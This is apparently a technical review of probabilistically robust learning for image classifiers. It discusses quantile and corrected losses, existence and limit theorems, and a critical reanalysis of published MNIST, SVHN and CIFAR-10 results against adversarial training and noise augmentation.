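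This learner does not need to know r. The guarantee holds for any fixed distribution over the perturbation set, so a user can choose the distribution after training, as long as the choice does not depend on the training sample. The guarantee does not extend to an attacker who picks a perturbation after seeing the picture and the classifier. It is also relative to the lowest worst-case error in the class, which may be high. If no network in the class has more than 50% adversarial accuracy, the theorem guarantees at most about 50% quantile accuracy, even if some network in the class could reach 90%.

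Raman and colleagues also consider keeping the worst-case loss but testing the classifier on a smaller perturbation set than the one used in training. They require that whenever a classifier errs at a perturbation in the smaller set, it errs throughout some ball of radius s that contains that perturbation and lies within the larger set. This excludes the isolated error points of the adversarial construction. Linear classifiers through the origin satisfy the condition if training covers a ball of radius 3s and testing covers one of radius s. Training against the larger ball then gives the learner a guarantee against every perturbation in the smaller one.

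## Misclassified points that cost nothing, and a corrected loss

The quantile 0-1 loss is zero when a classifier's errors fill no more than a share ρ of the perturbation set. Bungert and colleagues point out that the unperturbed input can be among these errors, so a classifier can get a training example wrong and still have zero loss on it.

Their example has two training points in the plane, one blue and one red. The natural classifier colours the plane blue on one side of a line and red on the other, and classifies both points correctly. A second classifier adds a thin red spike that crosses the line and covers the blue point. Suppose the perturbation set is a disc of radius 1 centred on the blue point, and the spike is 0.03 wide and ends just past the centre. The spike then fills about 0.96% of the disc, so the blue point's quantile loss is zero at ρ = 0.01. Both classifiers therefore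 have zero quantile loss, although the second misclassifies one of the two training points.

In adversarial training, a misclassified input always adds to the loss, because the perturbation set includes zero perturbation and the largest loss is therefore at least the loss on the unperturbed input. The quantile loss has no such lower bound. If the perturbation distribution r is uniform, the bound is missing even at ρ = 0, because an error at the unperturbed input alone has probability zero.

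In high dimensions, the region of error does not have to be thin, because a smaller cube around the picture fills almost none of the perturbation set. The softened error does not help much in this case. At ρ = 0.01, it is 0.96 for the spike in the plane, but only about 10⁻⁹²³ for a cube of half the usual radius around a CIFAR-10 picture.

Quantile accuracy counts such inputs as successes. A majority vote over many random perturbations would label them correctly, but running the classifier once on the picture itself would give the wrong label.

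Whether these unpenalized errors can add up over a whole dataset depends on how the data are spread. If the data density is nearly constant over distances of ε, randomly perturbed inputs have nearly the same distribution as clean ones. The clean error rate is then close to the error rate under noise, and a low quantile error keeps both small. The clean error rate can be much higher only if the data lie in a region that random perturbations almost always leave. This is plausible for photographs, since random pixel noise adds traces that clean photographs lack.

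### Charging for the error itself

Bungert and colleagues repair the objective by charging each example the larger of its own loss and its quantile loss:

max( ℓ(h(x), y), ρ-quantile loss ).

The ten losses used earlier have a quantile loss of 0.4 at ρ = 0.2. If the loss on the unperturbed picture is 0.3, the corrected loss is still 0.4. If the unperturbed loss is 2.0, which means the model misclassifies the picture, the corrected loss is 2.0.

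With the 0-1 loss, an input now fails if the classifier gets it wrong or if q, the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier, is greater than ρ. Suppose 100 test inputs divide as follows:

| | q at most ρ | q above ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input right | 90 | 4 |
| Unperturbed input wrong | 1 | 5 |

The original quantile error is 9%, because it ignores the one input in the lower left. The clean error is 6%. The corrected error is 10%, which is the clean error plus the 4% of inputs that the classifier gets right but that fail under perturbation. This decomposition always holds:

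corrected error = clean error + share of inputs with h(x) = y and q > ρ.

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Ryan Murray, 2021) had already shown that adversarial training has the same structure. The adversarial error is the clean error plus the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the decision boundary. The corrected loss keeps the clean error and softens the second term.

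Bungert and colleagues generalize the second term by assigning each correctly classified input a penalty Ψ(q), where Ψ is any function from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. A Ψ that jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ gives the hard threshold, Ψ(q) = min(q/ρ, 1) gives the softened error, and Ψ(q) = q gives the error rate under noise.

### Why the penalty measures a perimeter

A perturbation can change a correct label only by crossing the decision boundary, so the penalty applies only to inputs within ε of the boundary. These inputs form a strip along the boundary, and the area of a narrow strip is roughly its width times its length. The total penalty therefore measures the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies nearby. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary, so its penalty is zero.

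Suppose the data are spread evenly over a unit square, and the boundary is a straight line across it. At ε = 0.01, the strip within ε of the line covers 2% of the square. Both labels are equally common there, so the classifier gets about half of the strip's inputs right. Adversarial training counts these as errors too, which adds about 1 percentage point to the clean error. A winding boundary three times as long would add about 3 points, so adversarial training favors the straight line if both have the same clean error.

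Swapping the two labels can change this perimeter, though it doesn't change ordinary length. This is because the penalty counts blue points on the blue side and red points on the red side, and one class may be more common than the other near the boundary.

Ordinary perimeters also have a property called submodularity. For any two regions A and B,

Per(A ∪ B) + Per(A ∩ B) ≤ Per(A) + Per(B).

Two squares with sides of length 1 have a combined perimeter of 8. Placed side by side, they form a rectangle with perimeter 6, since the shared edge disappears. Bungert and colleagues prove that their penalty is submodular if Ψ is non-decreasing and concave (its slope never increases).

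The hard threshold is discontinuous and not concave, so the proof does not apply to it, and the property can fail. For example, suppose two separate red regions each fill 6% of the perturbation set of a correctly classified blue point, and ρ is 0.1. Under the hard threshold, either region alone gives an error of 0, but together they fill 12% and give an error of 1. With the softened error, each region alone gives 0.6, and the two together give 1, which is less than the sum of 1.2.

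### The penalty at small radii

Bungert and colleagues also compute what the penalty becomes when the radius shrinks. Assume that r is uniform over a round ball, the data have a continuous density and the boundary is smooth. At small ε the boundary looks flat from nearby, so for an input at distance tε from it, q is the share s(t) of the ball that lies beyond that distance. Adding up the penalties at all distances gives

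penalty ≈ ε · σ · (length of the boundary, weighted by the data density),

with σ = ∫ Ψ(s(t)) dt, where t runs from 0 to 1.

For adversarial training, σ is 1. For the hard threshold, Ψ(s(t)) is 1 up to the distance beyond which a share ρ of the ball lies, and 0 after that. So σ is v_ρ, the cap distance from the Gaussian model, for a ball of radius 1. At ρ = 0.01, σ is 0.93 in the plane but only 0.042 in 3,072 dimensions. At ρ = 1/2 and above, it is zero, which Bungert and colleagues describe as a degeneracy that the softened error corrects. For the softened error in 3,072 dimensions, σ is about 0.048 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.014 at ρ = 1/2.

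They conclude that for very small radii, probabilistically robust learning and adversarial training have the same regularising effect. Both do penalise the same weighted length, but probabilistically robust learning penalises it much less in high dimensions. At ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, its penalty is about as strong as the one from adversarial training with a radius 21 times smaller.

The limit also does not describe the spike, because the classifier stays fixed while ε shrinks, and any spike eventually becomes wide compared with the perturbation set. For adversarial training, Bungert and Kerrek Stinson studied the same limit in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) and proved a stronger form of convergence, under which the best classifiers converge too. For the probabilistic penalty, Bungert and colleagues prove half of what a similar result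 requires and leave the other half open.

### When a best classifier exists

Bungert and colleagues prove that if Ψ is concave and non-decreasing, the original and corrected objectives each have a minimizer among all measurable binary classifiers, for every data distribution. This result applies to the softened error but not to the hard threshold.

Their example with an oscillating boundary shows where the proof fails. A red and a blue point lie so close together that their perturbation discs overlap. Suppose the overlap is 20% of each disc, and ρ is 0.9 times that, or 0.18. If the classifier labels half of the overlap red and half blue, each point has q = 0.1, which is below ρ, so both pass. The shape of the halves does not matter, so the quantile error is zero whether the overlap is divided into two pieces, ten stripes or a million.

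As the stripes become finer, the classifiers approach an even mixture of red and blue throughout the overlap. That mixture is not a classifier with definite labels. Making the overlap entirely red gives the blue point q = 0.2, so that point fails, and making it entirely blue does the same to the red point. In either case the quantile error is 50%.

The existence proof uses such mixtures. A soft classifier assigns each input a number u between 0 and 1, which one can read as its degree of redness. A best soft classifier always exists, because any sequence of soft classifiers has a subsequence that converges in an averaged sense. A threshold t turns this best soft classifier into a hard one, which answers red wherever u is at least t. If Ψ is concave and non-decreasing, the average error of these hard classifiers over all thresholds is no higher than the error of the soft classifier, which is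 no higher than the lowest error that hard classifiers can approach. No hard classifier can have a lower error than that, so almost every threshold must give a best hard classifier.

With the hard threshold at ρ, the even mixture has an error of zero, because only 10% of each disc has the wrong colour on average. But every hard classifier made from it has an error of 50%, so this method of proof cannot find a best classifier. Best classifiers do exist in this example, since every striped one is perfect. Whether a best classifier always exists under the hard threshold remains open.

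The softened error removes the incentive for stripes. With an even split, each point has a softened error of 0.1/0.18, or 0.56. If one point gets the whole overlap, the errors are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Because the penalty is concave, concentrating errors on one point gives a lower average penalty than spreading them over two.

For soft classifiers, Bungert and colleagues prove that a solution exists under the hard threshold too, if the family of classifiers contains its own limits. Neural networks with continuous activation functions and a fixed bound on their weights satisfy this condition. The bound is necessary because the functions tanh(wx) approach a jump from −1 to 1 as w grows, and no network in the family has a jump. Linear classifiers satisfy the condition if the data and the perturbations have densities, as they do in the Gaussian model.

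### Small tolerances

The earlier discussion of the ends of the scale concerned the loss of a fixed classifier. A user of the method also needs to know whether the classifiers that minimise the objective approach those of adversarial training.

Bungert and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable softened error approaches the lowest adversarial error as ρ falls to zero. They allow all measurable classifiers and assume mild conditions on r that a uniform distribution satisfies. The result holds with and without the correction.

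The classifiers themselves may behave differently. The counterexample has three points on a line, which one can place as follows, with ε = 1:

| Position | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | blue | 2/5 |
| 0.5 | blue | 1/5 |
| 2.2 | red | 2/5 |

The perturbation sets of the last two points overlap between 1.2 and 1.5, so no classifier can protect both from an attacker. Leaving the point at 0.5 unprotected adds less error than leaving the other unprotected, and makes the lowest adversarial error 1/5. A classifier that predicts blue below 1.2 and red above achieves this error and classifies all three unperturbed points correctly.

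We now change the classifier's answer to red at the single position 0.5. The loss of the point at 0.5 cannot rise, because 15% of its perturbations fall in the red region and it already counted as a full failure. One perturbation of the point at 0 lands exactly on 0.5, but it has probability zero under a uniform r. The softened error therefore stays at 1/5, the lowest possible, for every ρ up to 0.15. However, the clean error rises from 0 to 1/5, and the adversarial error rises from 1/5 to 3/5 because an attacker can move the point at 0 to 0.5. The corrected loss does not prevent this, because it also assigns the point at 0.5 a loss of 1 both before and after the change.

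Bungert and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that any part of a perturbation set that contains a positive share of the data also has positive probability under r. Under this condition, if the best classifiers converge as ρ shrinks, their limit is a best classifier for adversarial training, apart from differences on a set that has probability zero for both the data and the perturbations. This again holds with and without the correction.

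A uniform r satisfies the condition if the data have a density, but not if they are a finite training set, because each training point has positive probability under the data but zero probability under r. The suggested remedy is an r that draws uniformly half the time and otherwise picks a data point from within the perturbation set. With this r, a perturbation of the example's first point lands on 0.5 with probability 1/6, and the altered classifier is no longer optimal at small tolerances.

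This choice of r would also have removed the spike. If no other training example lies within ε of a picture, half of the draws return the picture itself. A misclassified picture then has q of at least 1/2 and fails at any tolerance below 1/2, even under the original loss.

### Large tolerances

At the other end, the correction makes a clear difference. The softened error min(q/ρ, 1) is still defined when ρ exceeds 1, although ρ is then no longer a share of perturbations. For two inputs with q = 0.2, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, the losses are:

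| Tolerance ρ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, either version | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, original version | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, corrected version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As ρ grows, the corrected loss approaches 0 for correctly classified inputs and stays at 1 for misclassified ones, so the objective approaches the clean error that ERM minimises. Bungert and colleagues prove that the classifiers minimising the corrected objective also approach those minimising the clean error. The original objective approaches zero for every classifier and does not equal the clean error at any tolerance. They conclude that the corrected objective interpolates between ERM and adversarial training, and that the original does not, contrary to earlier claims.

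With the hard threshold, the corrected loss reaches the clean error at ρ = 1, because q can never exceed 1. The tolerance is also still a share of perturbations in this case.

The result does not fully carry over to cross-entropy, the loss that networks train on. For this loss, Bungert and colleagues replace the quantile with the tail mean and use the larger of the tail mean and the loss on the unperturbed input. The tail mean never falls below the average loss over the noise, which it equals at ρ = 1, so the trainable version gets close to noise augmentation but does not reach ERM.

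### What the correction rules out

Bungert and colleagues call a data point pathological if the classifier gets it wrong but gets a large proportion of its perturbations right. They say the corrected objective is guaranteed in theory to prevent such points, but they prove a narrower result. With probability one over the data, a classifier that minimises the corrected error gives a data point the less likely of the two labels only if it also gives that label to a positive share of the point's perturbations.

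If a classifier mislabels some points but labels all their perturbations correctly, changing its answer at those points lowers the clean error. The penalty stays the same because the changed points have probability zero under r, so the original classifier was not a minimiser. Bungert and colleagues proved this only for the limit ρ = 0 in the 2024 preprint and extended it to every tolerance below 1 in the 2026 journal version.

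A positive share can be tiny, so the result still allows a minimiser to get a point wrong and 99% of its perturbations right. For example, the altered classifier on the line minimises the corrected softened error at every ρ up to 0.15, yet it gets the middle point wrong and 85% of that point's perturbations right. The correction removes the spike in the two-point example because the blue point there would otherwise pass. Once an input fails because of its perturbations, getting the input itself right does not reduce the corrected loss.

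### Training with the corrected loss

The corrected training algorithm adds one step to the original. After updating α, it evaluates the tail-mean formula for each picture and compares the result with the loss on the unperturbed picture. If the result is larger, the algorithm takes the usual training step. Otherwise it follows the gradient of the unperturbed loss.

The second case should be uncommon. For the ten losses at ρ = 0.2, the tail mean is 3.2, so the correction has an effect only if the unperturbed loss exceeds 3.2. Stopping the search for α early raises this threshold to 3.5 at α = 2.0, the value reached after five updates in the earlier example.

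Bungert and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, with a small convolutional network and a radius of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255. They used the same settings for both versions at each tolerance, averaged three runs and measured adversarial accuracy with ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 the results were, in per cent:

| Training ρ | Version | Clean | Adversarial | ProbAcc(0.01) |
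|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | original | 81.73 | 0.24 | 69.96 |
| | corrected | 80.65 | 0.15 | 68.80 |
| 0.1 | original | 88.28 | 0.19 | 78.28 |
| | corrected | 88.15 | 0.14 | 78.81 |
| 0.3 | original | 89.97 | 7.20 | 80.87 |
| | corrected | 90.43 | 11.80 | 80.93 |
| 0.5 | original | 90.74 | 1.99 | 81.57 |
| | corrected | 91.51 | 1.93 | 81.21 |

The corrected loss did not consistently raise clean accuracy, even though it penalizes every clean error. Clean accuracy rose at the two larger tolerances and fell at the two smaller ones, and the four differences average almost exactly zero. Quantile accuracy shows no consistent change either. The results suggest that the correction does not lower accuracy overall, though both measures fell by about a point at ρ = 0.01.

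On MNIST, clean accuracy was always between 99.19% and 99.32%. Adversarial accuracy differed most clearly at ρ = 0.1, where it rose from 8.94% to 14.20% with the correction. At ρ = 0.3 it was 3.02% for both versions. Bungert and colleagues say both methods have a certain degree of adversarial robustness, but on CIFAR-10 six of the eight adversarial accuracies are below 2%. The other two, both at ρ = 0.3, are higher than those at the next smaller and larger values of ρ, probably because of variation between runs.

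### Pathological points in trained networks

To see whether pathological points occur in practice, Bungert and colleagues collected every CIFAR-10 training and test image that a trained network misclassified. They drew 100 random perturbations of each image and counted how many the network classified correctly. For the vast majority, it classified none correctly. The counts for the rest covered the whole range, up to nearly all 100. The published histograms show this pattern at all four tolerances, but the paper gives no total. At ρ = 0.01 the original method misclassifies about 1,800 of the 10,000 test images, so only a small share of those have even one correctly classified perturbation.

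Networks trained with the corrected loss also had pathological points, and there was no strong evidence that they had fewer. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to estimating the tail mean from a few random draws instead of computing it exactly. That probably contributes, but there are simpler reasons to expect no change. The theorem rules out only points whose perturbations are all classified correctly, it assumes an exact minimiser, and the training loss is not applied to test pictures.

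Some of these points can also arise under any training method, because an input just on the wrong side of a flat decision boundary has almost half of its perturbations on the right side. A misclassified input requires a curved boundary, such as the spike, only if more than half of its perturbations are classified correctly. The histograms do not include a network trained by ERM, so they cannot show whether the quantile objective makes such points more common.

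The accuracy figures indicate that the opposite kind of input, which a network gets right but which fails under perturbation, matters more. Clean accuracy minus quantile accuracy equals the share of these inputs minus the share that the network gets wrong but that pass. On CIFAR-10 at a tolerance of 0.01, this difference is between 9 and 12 points for all eight combinations of loss version and training tolerance. At least 9% of test pictures are therefore classified correctly but fail under perturbation, and both versions of the loss already penalise such inputs in training.

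## The 2022 experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

In the CIFAR-10 networks that Bungert and colleagues trained, quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(0.01), was 9 to 12 points below clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues, who introduced the method, had reported a difference of only 5.3 points and a higher quantile accuracy than any competing method. Their network also had almost no resistance to attack.

### Datasets, scores and competitors

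The experiments used three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (Street View House Numbers) and CIFAR-10. The perturbation set was a cube of radius 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. MNIST digits stay legible under this much larger change because they are bright strokes on a dark background. The perturbation distribution r was uniform over the cube in both training and testing. The MNIST network had four layers, and the other two datasets used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer residual network.

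Robey and colleagues measured each network's clean accuracy, accuracy against PGD and average accuracy under random noise. They also computed quantile accuracy at tolerances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, using 100 random perturbations of each test image. The appendix specifies ten steps of PGD for the MNIST attack but doesn't give the number of steps for SVHN or CIFAR-10.

They compared PRL with nine other methods. Two of these, ERM and noise augmentation, train on averages. Two more lie between the average and the worst case: the tilted loss, and the L^p norm with its Markov chain estimate. The other five are forms of adversarial training:

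- PGD training.
- FGSM, which replaces the PGD search with a single gradient step.
- TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on a picture and on its perturbed copy.
- MART, which gives extra weight to pictures that the network misclassifies.
- DALE, an earlier method from the same group, which adds random noise to the search steps and minimises the clean loss subject to a limit on the loss under attack.

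Robey and colleagues tuned PRL more than the other methods. They chose its tolerance ρ by cross-validation from eight values, and they also searched over the number of draws and the number of threshold updates. They do not say which score the cross-validation maximised. The appendix lists one setting each for PGD, TRADES, MART and DALE. TRADES, for example, has a weight that trades clean accuracy against robustness, and they fixed it at 6, the usual value in the literature.

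The paper reports its results without error bars and does not mention repeated runs. Sampling error from the test set is small on CIFAR-10, where a quantile accuracy near 88% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The variation between training runs is unknown and could matter for the smaller differences.

### Where the lead on CIFAR-10 comes from

The main CIFAR-10 results were, in per cent:

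| Training method | Clean | Adversarial | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| PRL | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

PRL has the highest quantile accuracy of all ten methods and loses about half a percentage point of clean accuracy compared with ERM. At ρ = 0.01, it beats PGD by more than six percentage points and DALE, the strongest competitor, by 5.65. Robey and colleagues write that it beats every baseline by more than six points, which is incorrect for DALE.

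Quantile accuracy depends on how often a network classifies the original images correctly and how stable its answers are under noise. Dividing ProbAcc(0.01) by clean accuracy gives a rough measure of stability, which is 98% for DALE, 94% for PRL and 84% for ERM. The measure is rough because ProbAcc(0.01) can include images that the network misclassifies but whose perturbed copies it classifies correctly.

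PRL is therefore much steadier than ERM but less steady than adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 8.99 points higher than DALE's, but its lead shrinks to 5.65 points under noise because it loses 5.27 points while DALE loses 1.93. PRL's advantage over ERM under noise comes instead from steadier predictions, since its clean accuracy is 0.56 points lower but it loses 9.94 fewer points.

PRL's lead over ERM grows as the tolerance gets stricter, from 5.10 points at ρ = 0.1 to 6.43 at 0.05 and 9.38 at 0.01. Robey and colleagues also state that its lead over the baselines grows, but the lead over DALE shrinks from 7.68 to 7.10 to 5.65, and the lead over PGD shrinks from 8.27 to 6.23. These leads shrink because PRL has more borderline pictures than the adversarially trained networks. About 2.9% of test pictures pass at ρ = 0.1 and fail at 0.01 for PRL, compared with 0.9% for DALE and 7.2%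 for ERM.

DALE must overtake PRL at some smaller tolerance. PGD finds a perturbation that fools the PRL network for more than 99% of pictures, and because the network's scores vary continuously, a small region around that perturbation normally fools it too. If PRL's lead kept shrinking by two points for every tenfold reduction in ρ, the two methods would be level at a tolerance of about one in 60,000. That estimate rests on only three measurements, and testing such a tolerance would take far more than 100 draws per picture.

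PRL's lead over noise augmentation is harder to interpret. Noise augmentation trains on the same kind of noise used in the test, yet its quantile accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within 0.05 points of ERM's at all three tolerances. Either training on random noise doesn't help here, which would be odd given how well PRL does with it, or the noise augmentation baseline was weak. The appendix doesn't give the baseline's settings. If cross-validation selected a ρ of 1 or more, PRL was a form of noise augmentation with twenty noise draws per image.

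### SVHN and MNIST

On the other two datasets the results were, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | Adversarial | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ERM | 94.44 | 2.72 | 89.42 |
| | Noise augmentation | 94.69 | 2.08 | 89.92 |
| | PGD | 91.19 | 44.89 | 83.82 |
| | DALE | 93.85 | 51.98 | 89.19 |
| | PRL | 95.00 | 3.11 | 91.74 |
| MNIST | ERM | 99.37 | 0.01 | 96.66 |
| | Noise augmentation | 99.42 | 5.23 | 97.30 |
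| | PGD | 99.16 | 94.45 | 98.34 |
| | PRL | 99.32 | 26.03 | 98.54 |

PRL again has the highest quantile accuracy, but by smaller margins. On SVHN it leads noise augmentation by 1.82 points and DALE by 2.55. Its lead over DALE comes partly from higher clean accuracy and partly from a higher ratio of quantile to clean accuracy, 96.6% against 95.0%. Of the five adversarial methods, only TRADES has a higher ratio than PRL on SVHN, at 97.3%, whereas on CIFAR-10 all five do. On MNIST, PRL and PGD have the same ratio, about 99.2%.

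Some of the SVHN numbers look doubtful. PGD and TRADES have the same ProbAcc(0.01), 83.82%, although they are almost five points apart at ρ = 0.05. This may be a copying error, but MART's accuracy drops similarly steeply between the two tolerances, so the PGD figure could be genuine. The network trained with FGSM is nearly five points more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which suggests that its training went wrong. Repeated runs would have settled both questions.

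The MNIST lead over PGD is 0.20 points, or 20 of 10,000 test images. This is little more than the sampling error and very small compared with PGD's 68-point lead in adversarial accuracy. A user choosing between these two networks therefore gives up almost nothing by taking the PGD network.

The same is nearly true of SVHN, where DALE's clean accuracy is only 0.59 points below ERM's. PRL is meant to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, and CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three datasets on which the best adversarial method loses much. The practical case for PRL therefore depends mostly on one dataset and one network architecture.

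The MNIST results omit DALE without explanation. A separate chapter of Robey's thesis includes an MNIST experiment with DALE, on a four-layer network at the same radius. The thesis chapter on PRL drops the L^p norm from the comparison but otherwise repeats the 2022 figures unchanged, including both doubtful SVHN entries. It still claims a lead of more than six points, and its account of the experiments no longer mentions that cross-validation determined ρ.

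### The missing comparison at a smaller radius

All the adversarial methods trained against attacks of the full radius, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues did not test the simpler approach of training against smaller attacks to recover clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points at a radius of 8/255 but by only 2.6 points at 2/255.

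A similar drop from ERM's 94.38% would leave about 91.8%. If that network were as steady under noise as DALE's, its ProbAcc(0.01) would be about 89.7%, a point above PRL's. A network trained at 2/255 could plausibly be that steady under random noise four times as large, because random noise changes a network's scores much less than an attack of the same size does, but only an experiment would settle it. Such a network would probably also keep some resistance to small attacks. Without this comparison, the experiments show that PRL beats full-strength adversarial training on quantile accuracy, but not that a quantile objective is needed to do so.

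### The tail mean as a test score

Robey and colleagues also measured the trained networks' tail mean of the loss at ρ = 0.05, averaged over the test set. PRL had clearly the lowest tail mean of all the methods compared, and they take this as further evidence that it is the best at imposing probabilistic robustness.

The result confirms that the algorithm lowers the kind of quantity it was designed to lower, and that the improvement carries over to new pictures. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because cross-entropy also depends on confidence. For example, two networks can both label all the worst perturbations of a picture correctly, but the tail mean is 0.51 for a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on each of them and 0.05 for one that gives it 0.95.

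Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, which puts them at a disadvantage on this score. For instance, Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a higher average loss under noise than their ordinary one, though part of that difference comes from wrong predicted labels. Quantile accuracy depends only on whether the predicted labels are right, so it is the better basis for comparing PRL with adversarial training.

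### Resistance to attack and the sweep over ρ

On CIFAR-10, PRL has an adversarial accuracy of 0.71%, which is lower than ERM's. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels defeats both networks almost every time. On SVHN, PRL is 0.4 points above ERM and more than 40 points below PGD. PRL is substantially more accurate than ERM under attack only on MNIST, where it reaches 26.03%, and attacks still succeed there on about three images in four.

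The two other intermediate methods, the tilted loss and the L^p norm, have higher adversarial accuracy than PRL on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The tilted loss reaches 8.93% on CIFAR-10 and 18.33% on SVHN, and the L^p norm reaches 3.24% and 18.30%. On MNIST both are below PRL, with 11.27% for the tilted loss and 3.91% for the L^p norm. Robey and colleagues say that PRL consistently outperforms both methods on clean accuracy, accuracy under noise and quantile accuracy, but they leave out adversarial accuracy. Their claim is correct apart from a tie and a difference of 0.01 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the tilted loss has 0.63 points less clean accuracy than PRL and 8.2 points more accuracy against PGD, so by the usual measure of a compromise between ERM and adversarial training it is closer to the middle. However, its quantile accuracy is 76.46%, below even ERM's.

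To show that PRL spans the range between average-case and worst-case training, Robey and colleagues trained networks at a series of tolerances ρ and plotted clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy. They report that adversarial accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls as ρ gets smaller. Their written description gives only the direction of these changes, so it would fit a rise in adversarial accuracy from 1% to 5% as well as one from 1% to 45%.

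In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Bungert and colleagues, adversarial accuracy under the original loss peaked at 7.20% at ρ = 0.3 and did not rise steadily as ρ fell. PGD training reached 47.07% in the 2022 experiments. At ρ = 0.01, the network was less accurate on clean images than the PGD-trained one and still had almost no resistance to attack. On MNIST, adversarial accuracy rose as ρ fell from 0.3 to 0.1, but only to 8.94%, compared with 94.45% for PGD training in the 2022 experiments.

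The sweep's results also cannot be combined with the main results, because each value of ρ produces a different network. On CIFAR-10, the PRL network with 93.82% clean accuracy and 88.55% quantile accuracy has 0.71% adversarial accuracy. Any network that resists attack better because of a smaller ρ also has lower clean accuracy, which reduces PRL's lead over DALE.

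## Later training methods and an independent benchmark

Robey and colleagues reported that PRL was more accurate under random noise than both noise augmentation and adversarial training. Other researchers have obtained different results. Noise augmentation works much better in their experiments than it did in 2022, and a large benchmark ranks adversarial training above methods designed for random noise. The benchmark's ranking depends heavily on how it treats test pictures that the classifier gets wrong before any noise is added.

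### Training on random corruption

A year before PRL, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) proposed minimising the expected loss under random perturbations. It scores a trained classifier by its error rate on randomly perturbed inputs, which is q averaged over the test set. A prediction counts as an error if it differs from the true label. If it were compared with the network's own prediction on the unperturbed input instead, a network that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly robust.

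Their method, corruption training, is noise augmentation with one random perturbation per picture in each pass through the data. A single perturbation gives a poor estimate of the average loss around a picture, but each training step averages over a batch, so the errors largely cancel. The method therefore takes no more computation than ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, averaging five runs. They give perturbation sizes in rescaled pixel units, in which 0.157 corresponds to about 8/255 and 0.5 therefore to about 25/255. Test accuracy was, in per cent:

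| Training | Clean | Noise at 8/255 | Noise at 25/255 | PGD attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Noise at 8/255 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
| Noise at 25/255 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

Training on noise of 8/255 raises accuracy under that noise by three points over ERM, whereas Robey and colleagues found no improvement. Noise training also beats PGD training by 4.3 points under the same noise. Almost all of that lead comes from higher clean accuracy, because the PGD network is as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones.

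Under noise of 25/255, the network trained on that noise is again the best, 3.8 points ahead of PGD. But the network trained on noise of 8/255 drops to 76.0%, ten points below the one trained with PGD at the same radius. So at 8/255, adversarial training protects better than noise augmentation against random noise three times as large.

Wang and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation can be the better choice when perturbations are random, especially since PGD training took about six times as long. They also advise training on more variable noise than one expects to meet. This can lower clean accuracy. In the table, the network trained at 25/255 has clean accuracy five points below that of ERM.

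Another experiment, on MNIST, weighted errors on the digit 8 a hundred times more heavily than errors on other digits. An ordinarily trained network overfitted, and noise raised its loss by orders of magnitude. A network trained with noise had a lower loss on noisy test digits than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect noise augmentation to generalise better than adversarial training. Their upper bound on its generalisation error grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, as it does for ordinary training. Earlier work had found that the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial loss grows at least with the square root of the input dimension. Wang and colleagues concede that high complexity does not prove a large error. In their measurements, though, the PGD network had 67.3% adversarial accuracy on training pictures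 and 40.1% on test pictures, a gap of 27.2 points. For every network, accuracy under noise differed by less than nine points between training and test pictures.

### Entropic value at risk

PRASS (2024) keeps the structure of PRL but replaces the tail mean with the entropic value at risk. At tolerance ρ, this is

min over t > 0 of (1/t) · ln( E[ exp(t · ℓ(h(x + δ), y)) ] / ρ ).

The formula comes from Markov's inequality. For any t, the probability that the loss reaches a level u is at most E[exp(tℓ)]/exp(tu). Setting this bound equal to ρ and solving for u gives the expression above. Every t therefore gives an upper bound on the ρ-quantile loss, and minimising over t gives the lowest one. The expression equals the exponentially tilted loss plus ln(1/ρ)/t. Robey and colleagues had objected that t has no clear relation to robustness, but here the user sets ρ and t is found by the minimisation.

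The entropic value at risk is never below the tail mean, so it is a looser bound on the quantile. For the ten losses used earlier, it is 4.38 at ρ = 0.2, compared with a tail mean of 3.2 and a quantile loss of 0.4. At ρ = 0.5, the three values are 3.05, 1.46 and 0.2. At ρ = 1, the entropic value at risk and the tail mean both equal the average loss.

The gradient of the entropic value at risk includes every sampled perturbation, weighted towards the high losses, while the gradient of the tail mean excludes those with losses below the threshold. This should make training steadier at moderate tolerances, but it does not help at small ones. With M random draws and a tolerance ρ no larger than 1/M, both measures equal the largest sampled loss. With twenty draws, tolerances of 1% and 5% therefore give the same result under either measure.

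### Adversarial examples with wide surroundings

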